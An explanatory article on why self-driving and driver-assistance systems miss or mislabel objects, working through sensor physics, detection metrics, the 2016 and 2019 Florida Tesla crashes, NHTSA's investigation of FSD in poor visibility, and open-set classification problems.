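# Perception failures in self-driving vehicles: unusual objects, partly hidden objects and animals on the road

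## How a self-driving car detects objects and decides to brake

A self-driving vehicle's perception system uses sensors and software to turn raw signals into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Other software then predicts where those objects will go and chooses when to steer or brake. Perception fails when an object is missing from the list or listed with the wrong details. An object can also be listed correctly and still have no effect on the driving. Unusual objects, partly hidden objects and animals are especially difficult because the software learns mainly from recordings of ordinary traffic, which rarely include a loose mattress or a moose.

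### Driver assistance and automated driving

People use "self-driving" for two kinds of product that differ in who is responsible for watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does all the driving, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 3 and 4 systems drive only within their operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light their makers designed them for.

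According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, a person using Level 2 features is driving, even with both feet off the pedals, but a person using a Level 3 feature is not, even in the driver's seat. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can change level several times in a trip. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when it calculates that a collision is imminent, is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

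At Level 2, the human is supposed to catch whatever the perception system misses, but this does not always work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people in total. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reported that in both crashes neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away.

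Driverless cars have no human driver on board to step in. The American public cannot buy one, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), but can ride in one. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

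A camera records colour, texture and writing, which makes it the best of the three main sensors for identifying objects. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). Glare, bad weather or a sudden change of light can spoil the image the software uses.

Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their return. An echo from 100 m away takes about two thirds of a microsecond. Thousands of these echoes form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Because lidar supplies its own light, the outline is as good at night as in daylight, but it does not show colour or lettering. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, and surfaces that absorb laser light send little of it back.

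Radar does the same with radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 GHz, and works far better in darkness and bad weather. It also measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, because an object moving towards or away from the sensor shifts the frequency of the echo. However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of how vehicles combine these sensors, notes that radar's low resolution limits detailed classification. Echoes can also bounce off several surfaces and produce "ghost" objects, or cancel each other out. Bendix, which makes collision-avoidance systems for lorries, warns its customers about both missed and false radar targets.

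To radar on a moving car, all stationary objects, including signs, guard rails, bridges and stopped vehicles, seem to approach at a speed set by the car's own motion. Software that discards the stationary background to reduce clutter therefore risks discarding obstacles too. In *RaMOD* (2026), which describes an experimental detector for moving objects, this filtering also removed some moving objects, mainly road users ahead travelling in the same direction but much more slowly. The carmaker Polestar warns owners in *Radar sensor limitations* that radar is much worse at detecting a vehicle ahead whose speed differs greatly from that of their own car.

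Because the sensors have different weaknesses, most developers of driverless cars combine them, a step known as sensor fusion. Waymo (2026) says its lidar and radar compensate when something limits a camera's view. Tesla, by contrast, relies only on cameras.

### From sensor to brake

Few companies publish the steps between a sensor reading and braking, but the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes them in detail for one system. The report covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle run by Uber killed a pedestrian. The vehicle's automated driving system was still in development, and a human operator was on board. The software is long out of date, but systems built from separate modules still usually follow the same steps. A cyclist 150 m ahead, near the right-hand edge of the road, can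 serve as an example.

The car's sensors first have to pick up the cyclist. Uber's long-range radar could return an echo from the cyclist up to 180 m away, within a cone 20 degrees wide. The lidar had a range of more than 100 m and would normally contribute later. How early the cameras helped depended on the cyclist's size and visibility.

Detection separates the cyclist from the road and background and draws a box around the cyclist. A detector often proposes several boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression deletes apparent duplicates. Classification labels the box. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for anything unknown. Many newer networks detect and classify in one pass.

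Tracking links an object's detections over time. A single lidar sweep gives the object's position, and a series of sweeps also gives its heading and speed. The software uses this history and the object's label to predict several possible paths. Uber's system assigned each kind of road user a typical goal, so it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as static and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it already lay directly in the car's path. The label the software gives the cyclist therefore affects whether the car slows down, even when the sensors have measured the cyclist's position perfectly.

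In the last step, the planner changes the car's speed or direction, usually gently, if the cyclist's predicted path crosses the car's own. Uber treated any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² as an emergency. In an emergency, the system held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and introduced it because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after that second, the car braked up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber later changed the design so that the car would also brake at its limit to reduce the force of an impact.

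### Four kinds of failure

A self-driving car can fail to detect or respond to an object in four ways, and the experiments in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) include examples of all four. *Fail2Drive* tested seven driving models on 200 short routes in a simulator, pairing ordinary scenes with versions that differed in one respect, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian.

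A *missed detection* means the system reports no object where there is one. For example, the model TransFuser++ drew no box around a large obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. This has also happened on real roads. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that a Tesla in Florida had identified the lorry crossing its path.

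A *wrong label* means that the system detects an object but misidentifies it. HiP-AD, a camera-only model, labelled some animals as pedestrians, especially those with long, visible legs. This is not always dangerous, because a car that brakes for a deer labelled as a pedestrian still avoids hitting it. The models did worse with pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored.

A *wrong position* is an error in an object's location, size or angle. When a car was parked at an odd angle, both TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the angle that parked cars had in their training scenes.

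An *ignored detection* is a correct detection that does not change the driving when it should. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road, but planned to continue at full speed and hit it. Better sensors would not have prevented the crash, because the model had already detected the vehicle. PlanT 2.0, another model in the test, receives the true position of every object directly from the simulator, so it makes no detection errors, but its combined score still fell by 25% on the unfamiliar routes.

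All four failures look the same to a bystander because the car does not brake. Telling them apart requires the vehicle's internal records. One failure can also lead to another, as when Uber's software labelled an object "other" and the planner therefore disregarded it, even though the lidar had measured it well.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A detector gives each box a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. Suppose a stretch of road holds 10 real objects and the software, with a threshold of 0.5, reports 8 boxes, 6 of which match real objects. The other 2 boxes are false alarms, and the software has missed 4 objects. Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of real objects that the system detects, is 6/10, or 60%.

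Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might produce 12 boxes, of which 8 are correct and 4 are false alarms. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 67%. On the road, a false alarm can cause phantom braking, where the car brakes for an obstacle that is absent or irrelevant and the driver behind has to react. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both missed objects and false alarms requires a better detector.

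The count also needs a rule for when a box "corresponds" to an object. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover between them:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If a car measures 2 m by 4 m from above and the software predicts a box of the same size 1 m too far forward, the overlap is 6 m² and the union is 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a hit. If the box is 2 m too far forward, the IoU drops to 0.33, and these tests record both a missed detection and a false alarm, even though the software found the car and only misjudged its position.

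An average also doesn't show which objects the system missed. Missing one child in the lane matters more than missing four cars in a distant car park. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly connected to the planning that follows.

### How far ahead detection must succeed

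A detection is only useful if it comes early enough. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 100 km/h, which is 27.8 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s uses up 13.9 m. Braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's system, takes another 55.1 m. The total is about 69 m.

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Braking distance | Total | Total with one extra second of delay |
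|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 14 m | 55 m | 69 m | 97 m |
| 130 km/h | 18 m | 93 m | 111 m | 147 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and any delay before braking adds the distance the car travels in that time. Uber's medium-range radar reached 65 m, slightly too short for a stop from 100 km/h even if it had recognised an obstacle at the edge of its range. The half-second delay is also an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one when the software needs several sweeps to identify an object. On a slippery road that allows only half the deceleration, stopping from 100 km/h takes about 124 m.

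Late detection still helps, but the benefit is limited. If the car begins its half-second of processing when the obstacle is 50 m away, it is still travelling at about 59 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

### Separate modules and end-to-end models

The Uber design is modular, meaning that each piece of software passes its results to the next. Engineers can inspect the results passed at each step, but information from the original sensor data can be lost there. An end-to-end model is trained as a whole to make the final driving decision from sensor input. In its purest form, it turns camera images directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems.

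The division between modular and end-to-end systems is less sharp than the marketing suggests. Guan and colleagues explain that many modern end-to-end systems keep internal maps or lists of objects and train them together with the planner. The Waymo model described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) learns end to end but still outputs explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo argues that purely end-to-end systems are not safe enough at its scale. Axios observes that this argument also serves Waymo's interests, because the company has a long head start.

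Both designs can miss an object because they depend on what they learned from examples. A modular system may never draw a box around an unfamiliar shape, or the next module may disregard the box. In an end-to-end model, the shape may not affect the steering or braking, and without an object list it is harder to find out why. The models tested in *Fail2Drive*, most of them end-to-end, successfully completed 22.8% fewer routes on average in unfamiliar scenes. The tests took place in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the figure applies to real roads. A separate safety check offers limited protection because it cannot reject a path for running into an object that no part of the system has registered.

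## Why a white lorry crossing the road was not detected

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) into the side of an articulated lorry that was turning across its lane. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was steering the car and controlling its speed. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the driver died. On 1 March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Trailers are among the largest objects on the road, so small size cannot explain why the system missed them.

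### The Williston crash

The afternoon was clear and the road was dry. The car was heading east on US Highway 27A, a divided road with two lanes each way and a 65 mph speed limit. The lorry came from the opposite direction and turned left across the eastbound lanes. The car hit the right side of the trailer, passed underneath it and lost its roof.

The car came over a low crest about 345 m before the junction. The NTSB calculated that from there the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. A car at that speed needs about 95 m to stop, assuming half a second of delay and firm braking at 7 m/s². However, the lorry blocked the lane for only part of the 10.4 seconds. A witness driving behind the lorry saw the car come over the crest before the lorry began to turn.

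Tesla gave investigators the data stored in the car. Autopilot's cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 1 minute 35 seconds. The road ahead was probably empty for most of that time, so the stronger evidence of a missed detection is that the NTSB found no record of the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated. The planner had nothing to respond to because the system had not detected the lorry.

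The driver did not respond either. His last input was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

### The Delray Beach crash

The second crash happened at 6:17 a.m., shortly before dawn, on a stretch of US Highway 441 without street lighting. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a lorry left a farm driveway, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and crossed the road at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit the left side of the trailer and passed underneath. The driver had switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash and the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before it. Again there was no warning and no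 braking.

This time Tesla was able to supply video and more detailed information about the sensors. According to Tesla, the camera software did not consistently detect and track the lorry as it crossed. No camera detection matched a radar detection at any time.

To stop in time, the system would have had to predict the lorry's path while the lorry was still crossing the turning lane to the right of the car. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, roughly 13 m from the front of the lorry. At 11 mph the lorry took about 2.6 seconds to move 13 m, and in that time the car covered about 80 m. Stopping from 69 mph takes about 83 m on the same assumptions as before, so a system that waited until the lorry was directly in front of the car would have started braking slightly too late to stop.

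### Was the bright sky to blame?

In June 2016 Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the Williston driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. The NTSB instead concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path".

The NTSB's evidence makes glare, which is stray light that washes out the image, an unlikely cause. The witness said that sun glare was not a problem, and the sun was high in the sky behind the car, so it was not shining into the forward camera. The sun's position is still compatible with Tesla's account, because low contrast, meaning that an object and its background are about equally bright, can occur without glare. The sun would have lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera, and a sunlit white panel can be almost as bright as the sky.

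Investigators recovered images from the camera's memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event. Without images from the crash, nobody can measure how bright the trailer was compared with its background, so the evidence neither confirms nor rules out low contrast as a contributing cause.

There is better evidence that the system would have had trouble with a crossing lorry of any colour. After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The NTSB reported that the Tesla's emergency braking avoided a crash in most rear-end scenarios, but that neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking systems. None of their systems in cars up to the 2016 model year were designed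 to brake for crossing traffic. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

The Delray Beach crash supports the same conclusion. It happened before dawn, without a brightly lit sky, but another Autopilot system still failed to respond to a trailer. In both crashes, a long vehicle was moving across the road, side-on to the car.

Tesla did not design the system for crossing traffic, so nobody should have relied on it there, but that does not explain what went wrong inside the system. The published evidence points to several weaknesses in how cameras and radar deal with a crossing trailer, and these can add up. It does not identify one faulty step for either crash.

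### How low contrast weakens an edge

A camera image is a grid of brightness values. The early layers of a typical detection network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which mark edges. Later layers combine the edges into outlines and parts, such as wheels, and then into whole vehicles. If the edges are weak, every later layer receives less information.

One common measure of contrast is

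C = |L₁ − L₂| / L₂

where L₁ is the brightness of the object and L₂ that of the background. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 100. A dark green trailer with a brightness of 10 has a contrast of 90%, but a sunlit white one with a brightness of 95 has a contrast of only 5%. Every camera also adds some random noise. If the noise typically shifts a pixel by 2 units, it hardly affects a step of 90 but can break up a step of 5.

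Overexposure can completely remove the edge between the trailer and the sky. Each pixel has a maximum value, and if the trailer and the sky both exceed it, the camera records them as the same white. Later processing of that image cannot recover the edge. When only part of the outline is visible, the object's confidence score is likely to be lower and may fall below the threshold.

Low contrast rarely hides a whole lorry, though. On a level road, the parts of a trailer above camera height are seen against the sky or distant trees, but the wheels and the shadow underneath are against the road, where they usually stand out. A good detector could use these to find the lorry, but whether it does depends partly on which features it learned to use.

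### Why the side of a trailer is an unusual view

Drivers mostly follow other vehicles, so a forward camera mostly records the backs of vehicles. The rear of a car or lorry is compact, with a lamp on each side, a number plate and wheels close together. The emergency braking in the Williston car was intended for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, which a camera normally records from behind.

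From the side, a trailer is a long, plain rectangle raised off the ground. At Delray Beach, the trailer's lower edge was 1.1 m above the road. From 30 m away, the back of a car 1.8 m wide takes up about 3 degrees of the camera's view, while a trailer 16 m long takes up about 30 degrees. The wheels are near the ends, so the road is visible under the trailer between them. Software that looks for clear road may treat this gap as drivable, although the car is too tall to fit through it.

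Tesla acknowledged to the NTSB that its system could be slow to classify a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a target or threat, or could fail to do so. At 69 mph, a car travels 31 m during a one-second delay.

### Why radar did not make up for the camera

Both cars had a forward radar, which bright sky and white paint do not affect. A metal trailer can return a strong echo, but a crossing lorry can look like part of the roadside on radar.

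The Doppler effect does not reveal sideways movement. A lorry crossing in front of a car moves almost entirely sideways, so radar measures almost the same closing speed for it as for the stationary background. At Delray Beach, the front of the lorry was moving at 4.9 m/s. When it was 5 degrees to the right of the car's path, only 4.9 × sin 5°, or about 0.4 m/s, was towards the car. The radar would have needed to distinguish a closing speed of about 31.2 m/s from the 30.7 m/s of a stationary object in the same direction.

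Software that filters out stationary clutter can therefore discard a crossing lorry as well. This is more likely if the radar measures height poorly, because it then cannot easily tell a trailer from a sign above the road. A trailer's flat metal side also reflects radio waves rather like a mirror, so unless it faces the car squarely, most of the energy bounces off in another direction.

The NTSB did not establish which of these effects, if any, occurred at Delray Beach. The lack of a match could mean that the radar received no usable echo, or that the software discarded the echo as clutter. The radar and camera might also have detected the lorry at different moments, or at positions too far apart for the software to treat the two detections as one object.

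### What happens when both sensors must agree

Tesla told the NTSB that its automatic emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree. A similar rule applied in the Williston crash, at least to objects that the camera detected but could not classify as vehicles. According to the NTSB, the car would brake for such an object only if the radar also detected it.

Suppose a camera detects 95% of obstacles and a radar 90%, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both sensors to detect an obstacle would catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of obstacles, while a rule that requires only one would catch 1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 99.5%.

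| Rule for braking | Obstacles detected | Missed per 10,000 obstacles | False alarms per 10,000 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 95% | 500 | 100 |
| Radar alone | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both must agree | 85.5% | 1,450 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 99.5% | 50 | 199 |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, but the system then misses more obstacles than either sensor would on its own, and 29 times as many as a system that accepts a detection from either sensor. Accepting either sensor raises the false alarm rate to 1.99%.

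A carmaker might still choose the "both" rule because nearly every scene on a motorway is free of obstacles. If the software judged ten scenes a second, an hour of clear road would produce about 716 false alarms with the "either" rule and about 4 with the "both" rule. Designers have good reason to limit phantom braking, although Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its four-year investigation after citing a low demonstrated hazard. At Level 2, a designer can also argue that the driver is there to catch what the system misses.

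The figures in the table are too optimistic because some obstacles are hard for both sensors, so their errors are not independent. For example, crossing trailers might make up 2% of all obstacles, with the camera detecting only 30% of them and the radar only 20%. The overall detection rates could still be 95% and 90% if both sensors did slightly better on everything else. The system would then detect just 6% of crossing trailers with the "both" rule and 44% with the "either" rule. With the "either" rule, it would miss about 1.4% of all obstacles, nearly three times the 0.5% calculated by assuming independent errors, and almost four fifths of those misses would be crossing trailers.

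Repeated measurements can also fail together. A camera that misses a white trailer in one image will probably miss it in the next, because the light and viewing angle have hardly changed, so ten images a second do not provide ten independent chances to detect it. False alarms can also coincide, for example when a metal bridge produces both a strong echo and a dark shape in the image. Developers have to measure how often the sensors fail together, which requires enough examples of rare cases.

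### Cameras alone in glare, dust and fog

In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its driver-assistance systems and rely entirely on cameras. This ended conflicts between camera and radar readings, but it also left no radar to compensate when the cameras had a poor view. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal, though he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone.

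The table partly supports this argument. With those figures, a camera alone detects more obstacles than the "both" rule and raises half as many false alarms as the "either" rule. But if, for example, glare cuts the camera's detection rate from 95% to 30% and the radar still detects 90%, the "either" rule detects 93% of obstacles, compared with 30% for the camera alone.

Glare lowers contrast by adding roughly the same amount of stray light to the object and the background. A car with a brightness of 40 against a background of 100 has a contrast of 60%. Add 500 units of stray light to both and the contrast is 60/600, or 10%. Fog and dust weaken contrast with distance, approximately as

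C(d) = C₀e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d the distance and V the visibility, defined here as the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 5%. In fog with a visibility of 200 m, a black car 100 m away has a contrast of about 22% against the horizon. A grey car that starts with a contrast of 40% is down to about 9%.

NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's camera-only system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs in these conditions. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

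NHTSA published two summaries that day under the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one for each stage. They list nine incidents, including one death. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that ordinary conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. The NHTSA investigators found that in each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

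These were vehicles ahead in the car's path, and emergency braking had handled targets of this kind fairly well in the 2016 tests. Poor visibility can therefore cause a camera system to fail even when the object is familiar.

The investigation concentrates on a second layer of software, which Tesla calls degradation detection. It is meant to recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. This is difficult because an image of an empty road can look very similar to one in which dust hides a car. Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them.

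Nine incidents among millions of cars are not enough to work out how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because NHTSA did not publish the distance FSD had covered in such conditions and the count is probably incomplete. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting. The investigators are also analysing six later incidents that may be related.

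On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update for detecting degraded camera performance or which cars had it.

The next public step came on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter containing 24 requests. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA believes is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras without radar. Electrek, guessing from the title, suspects that the document shows radar detecting things that cameras miss.

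Other requests in the letter relate more directly to the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. It also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime.

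Tesla was due to answer by 12 August but asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for these eight to 23 September. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to 13 October and shows no outcome for the case.

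Tesla's detailed defence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked to keep an entire earlier answer confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026) seeks similar protection for data on eight incidents. Carmakers often have commercial reasons for such requests, but outsiders therefore cannot check Tesla's claim about the three incidents.

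Some evidence suggests that FSD now responds to crossing traffic. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes an owner's video in which a car on FSD stops halfway across a junction as another driver runs a stop sign. The video shows that the system can do this, but Tesla chose to publicise it, so it isn't evidence of how reliably the system does so.

### Keeping a system to the roads it suits

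Besides improving perception, carmakers could prevent a crash like the one at Williston by making a system that cannot handle crossing traffic unavailable where traffic crosses. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for.

Tesla already advised drivers in its owner's manual to use automatic steering only on motorways and other roads with controlled access, but the software did not enforce this. At Williston, Autopilot used map data to identify the type of road and set a maximum speed, so the car had the information it needed to apply a stricter limit. The system would still have allowed up to 90 mph on a road with junctions and private driveways. After the crash, Tesla changed the software so that how soon the car warned a driver to hold the wheel depended partly on the type of road,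 but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

The road at Delray Beach was just as unsuitable, with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. By the time the NTSB reported on that crash in January 2020, the other five carmakers had given acceptable responses to the recommendation, but Tesla had not formally replied. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. It also criticised NHTSA, which had declined to develop a way of checking that manufacturers had such limits.

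During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, however, Tesla had argued that under SAE's definitions, limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

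An attentive driver probably would have prevented both Florida crashes, so Tesla's argument has some merit. But it depends on drivers watching an automated system for long periods when it rarely needs help, which people do poorly, according to research cited by the NTSB. It also depends on drivers knowing which objects the system is likely to miss. A driver who has watched Autopilot brake for dozens of cars ahead has little reason to suspect that it will not brake for a lorry seen from the side.

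## Why classifiers mislabel or ignore unfamiliar objects

The trailers in the Florida crashes belonged to a familiar category, but the cameras recorded them from an unusual side. Some objects on the road, such as a fallen wardrobe or a hay bale, belong to no category the software has learned. Even if a camera records such an object sharply, the perception system may mislabel it or fail to detect it. Both errors can come from how developers train the software, so a better camera will not necessarily fix them.

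### Choosing from a fixed list

A closed-set classifier must choose among a fixed list of labels. The network first calculates a score for each label, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where zᵢ is the score for label i and K is the number of labels. Suppose the list is "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicycle", and an object receives scores of 4, 1 and 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, the probability of "vehicle" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 91%. The sum comes out the same whether the object is a car or a wardrobe lying on its side. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

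The 91% measures how much better the object matches "vehicle" than the other two labels, not how closely it resembles the vehicles in the training data. If all three scores drop by 10, to −6, −9 and −9, softmax still returns 91%, because only the differences between scores count. Weak evidence for every label can therefore produce as high a probability as strong evidence. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 2 raises "vehicle" to 99.5%, so a strange object with one exaggerated feature, such as a huge flat metal side, can get a higher probability than an ordinary car, a problem researchers call overconfidence.

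One response is to add a label for objects that fit no other class, as Uber did with "other". *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) distinguishes "known unknowns", which developers can collect as training examples for such a label, from "unknown unknowns", which appear only after training. Because the range of possible objects is endless, the examples can cover only a small part of it. A network that learned "other" from bins and traffic cones may still classify a wardrobe as a vehicle.

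Some detectors instead convert each label's score z to a probability separately, using the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so every probability can be low at once. An object that scores −3 on all labels gets about 5% for each. This avoids the false certainty, but 5% is below any usual threshold, so the software drops the box and misses the object instead of mislabeling it. Developers can also calculate a separate score for how unfamiliar an object is, but only if the system has already located the object.

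### How training teaches a detector to ignore objects

To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects on the list. The standard training method counts every region without a box as background. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, explain what follows from this in Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector. Its first stage proposes regions and gives each one an "objectness" score p between 0 and 1. For a region that counts as background, the training penalty is

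−ln(1 − p)

Suppose a training image shows a sofa beside the road and nobody has drawn a box around it. If the network gives the sofa an objectness of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, compared with only 0.1 for an objectness of 0.1. Training reduces these penalties, so it lowers the score of a real object that the network had correctly found.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by deleting random shares of the labelled boxes from two standard image collections. For comparison, they deleted whole images, keeping the total number of boxes equal. Detectors trained on fewer, fully labelled images did better than detectors trained on more images with missing boxes, so the missing boxes did more harm than the loss of examples alone would explain. Treating unlabelled regions as unknown rather than empty recovered part of the difference.

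In that experiment, each kind of object kept some of its labels, but a kind that is not on the list has no boxes at all, so every time it appears in the training images, the detector is trained to treat it as background. Labelling everything is hardly practical. For COCO, one of the two collections, just marking which objects appeared in 328,000 images took about 30,000 hours of work, and *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) notes that many objects in it still have no label.

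In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on street images with seven labels, including "car", "pedestrian" and "trailer", then tested how many unfamiliar objects it could find. They counted an object as found if the detector drew a box around it, whatever the label. The detector found 25.5% of the objects in the RoadObstacle test set and 28.7% in LostAndFound. It found 60.9% in RoadAnomaly, a set of pictures from the web, but with 6,772 false alarms for 445 objects found. Some of those false alarms may be correct boxes around ordinary cars, because the count treated every box as a report of an unfamiliar object.

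The same researchers then painted artificial objects into the training scenes and gave them their own label. Recall on RoadObstacle rose to 85.2%. The test images had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information to find most of the objects, but the first detector had not been trained to report them.

### New kinds, rare forms and rare settings

Researchers call a wardrobe an out-of-distribution object if objects of its type were absent from the training data or not labelled in it. A closed-set classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot classify the wardrobe correctly if the list has no label for furniture.

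A classifier that has a label for lorries may still fail to recognise an overturned one, because the image shows axles and a bare underside instead of the features that usually lead to that label. A person in a dinosaur costume poses the same difficulty. A pedestrian walking along a motorway looks normal but is in a rare setting. Adding labels helps with objects that have none, such as wardrobes, but not with the lorry or the pedestrian, which need more varied training examples under existing labels.

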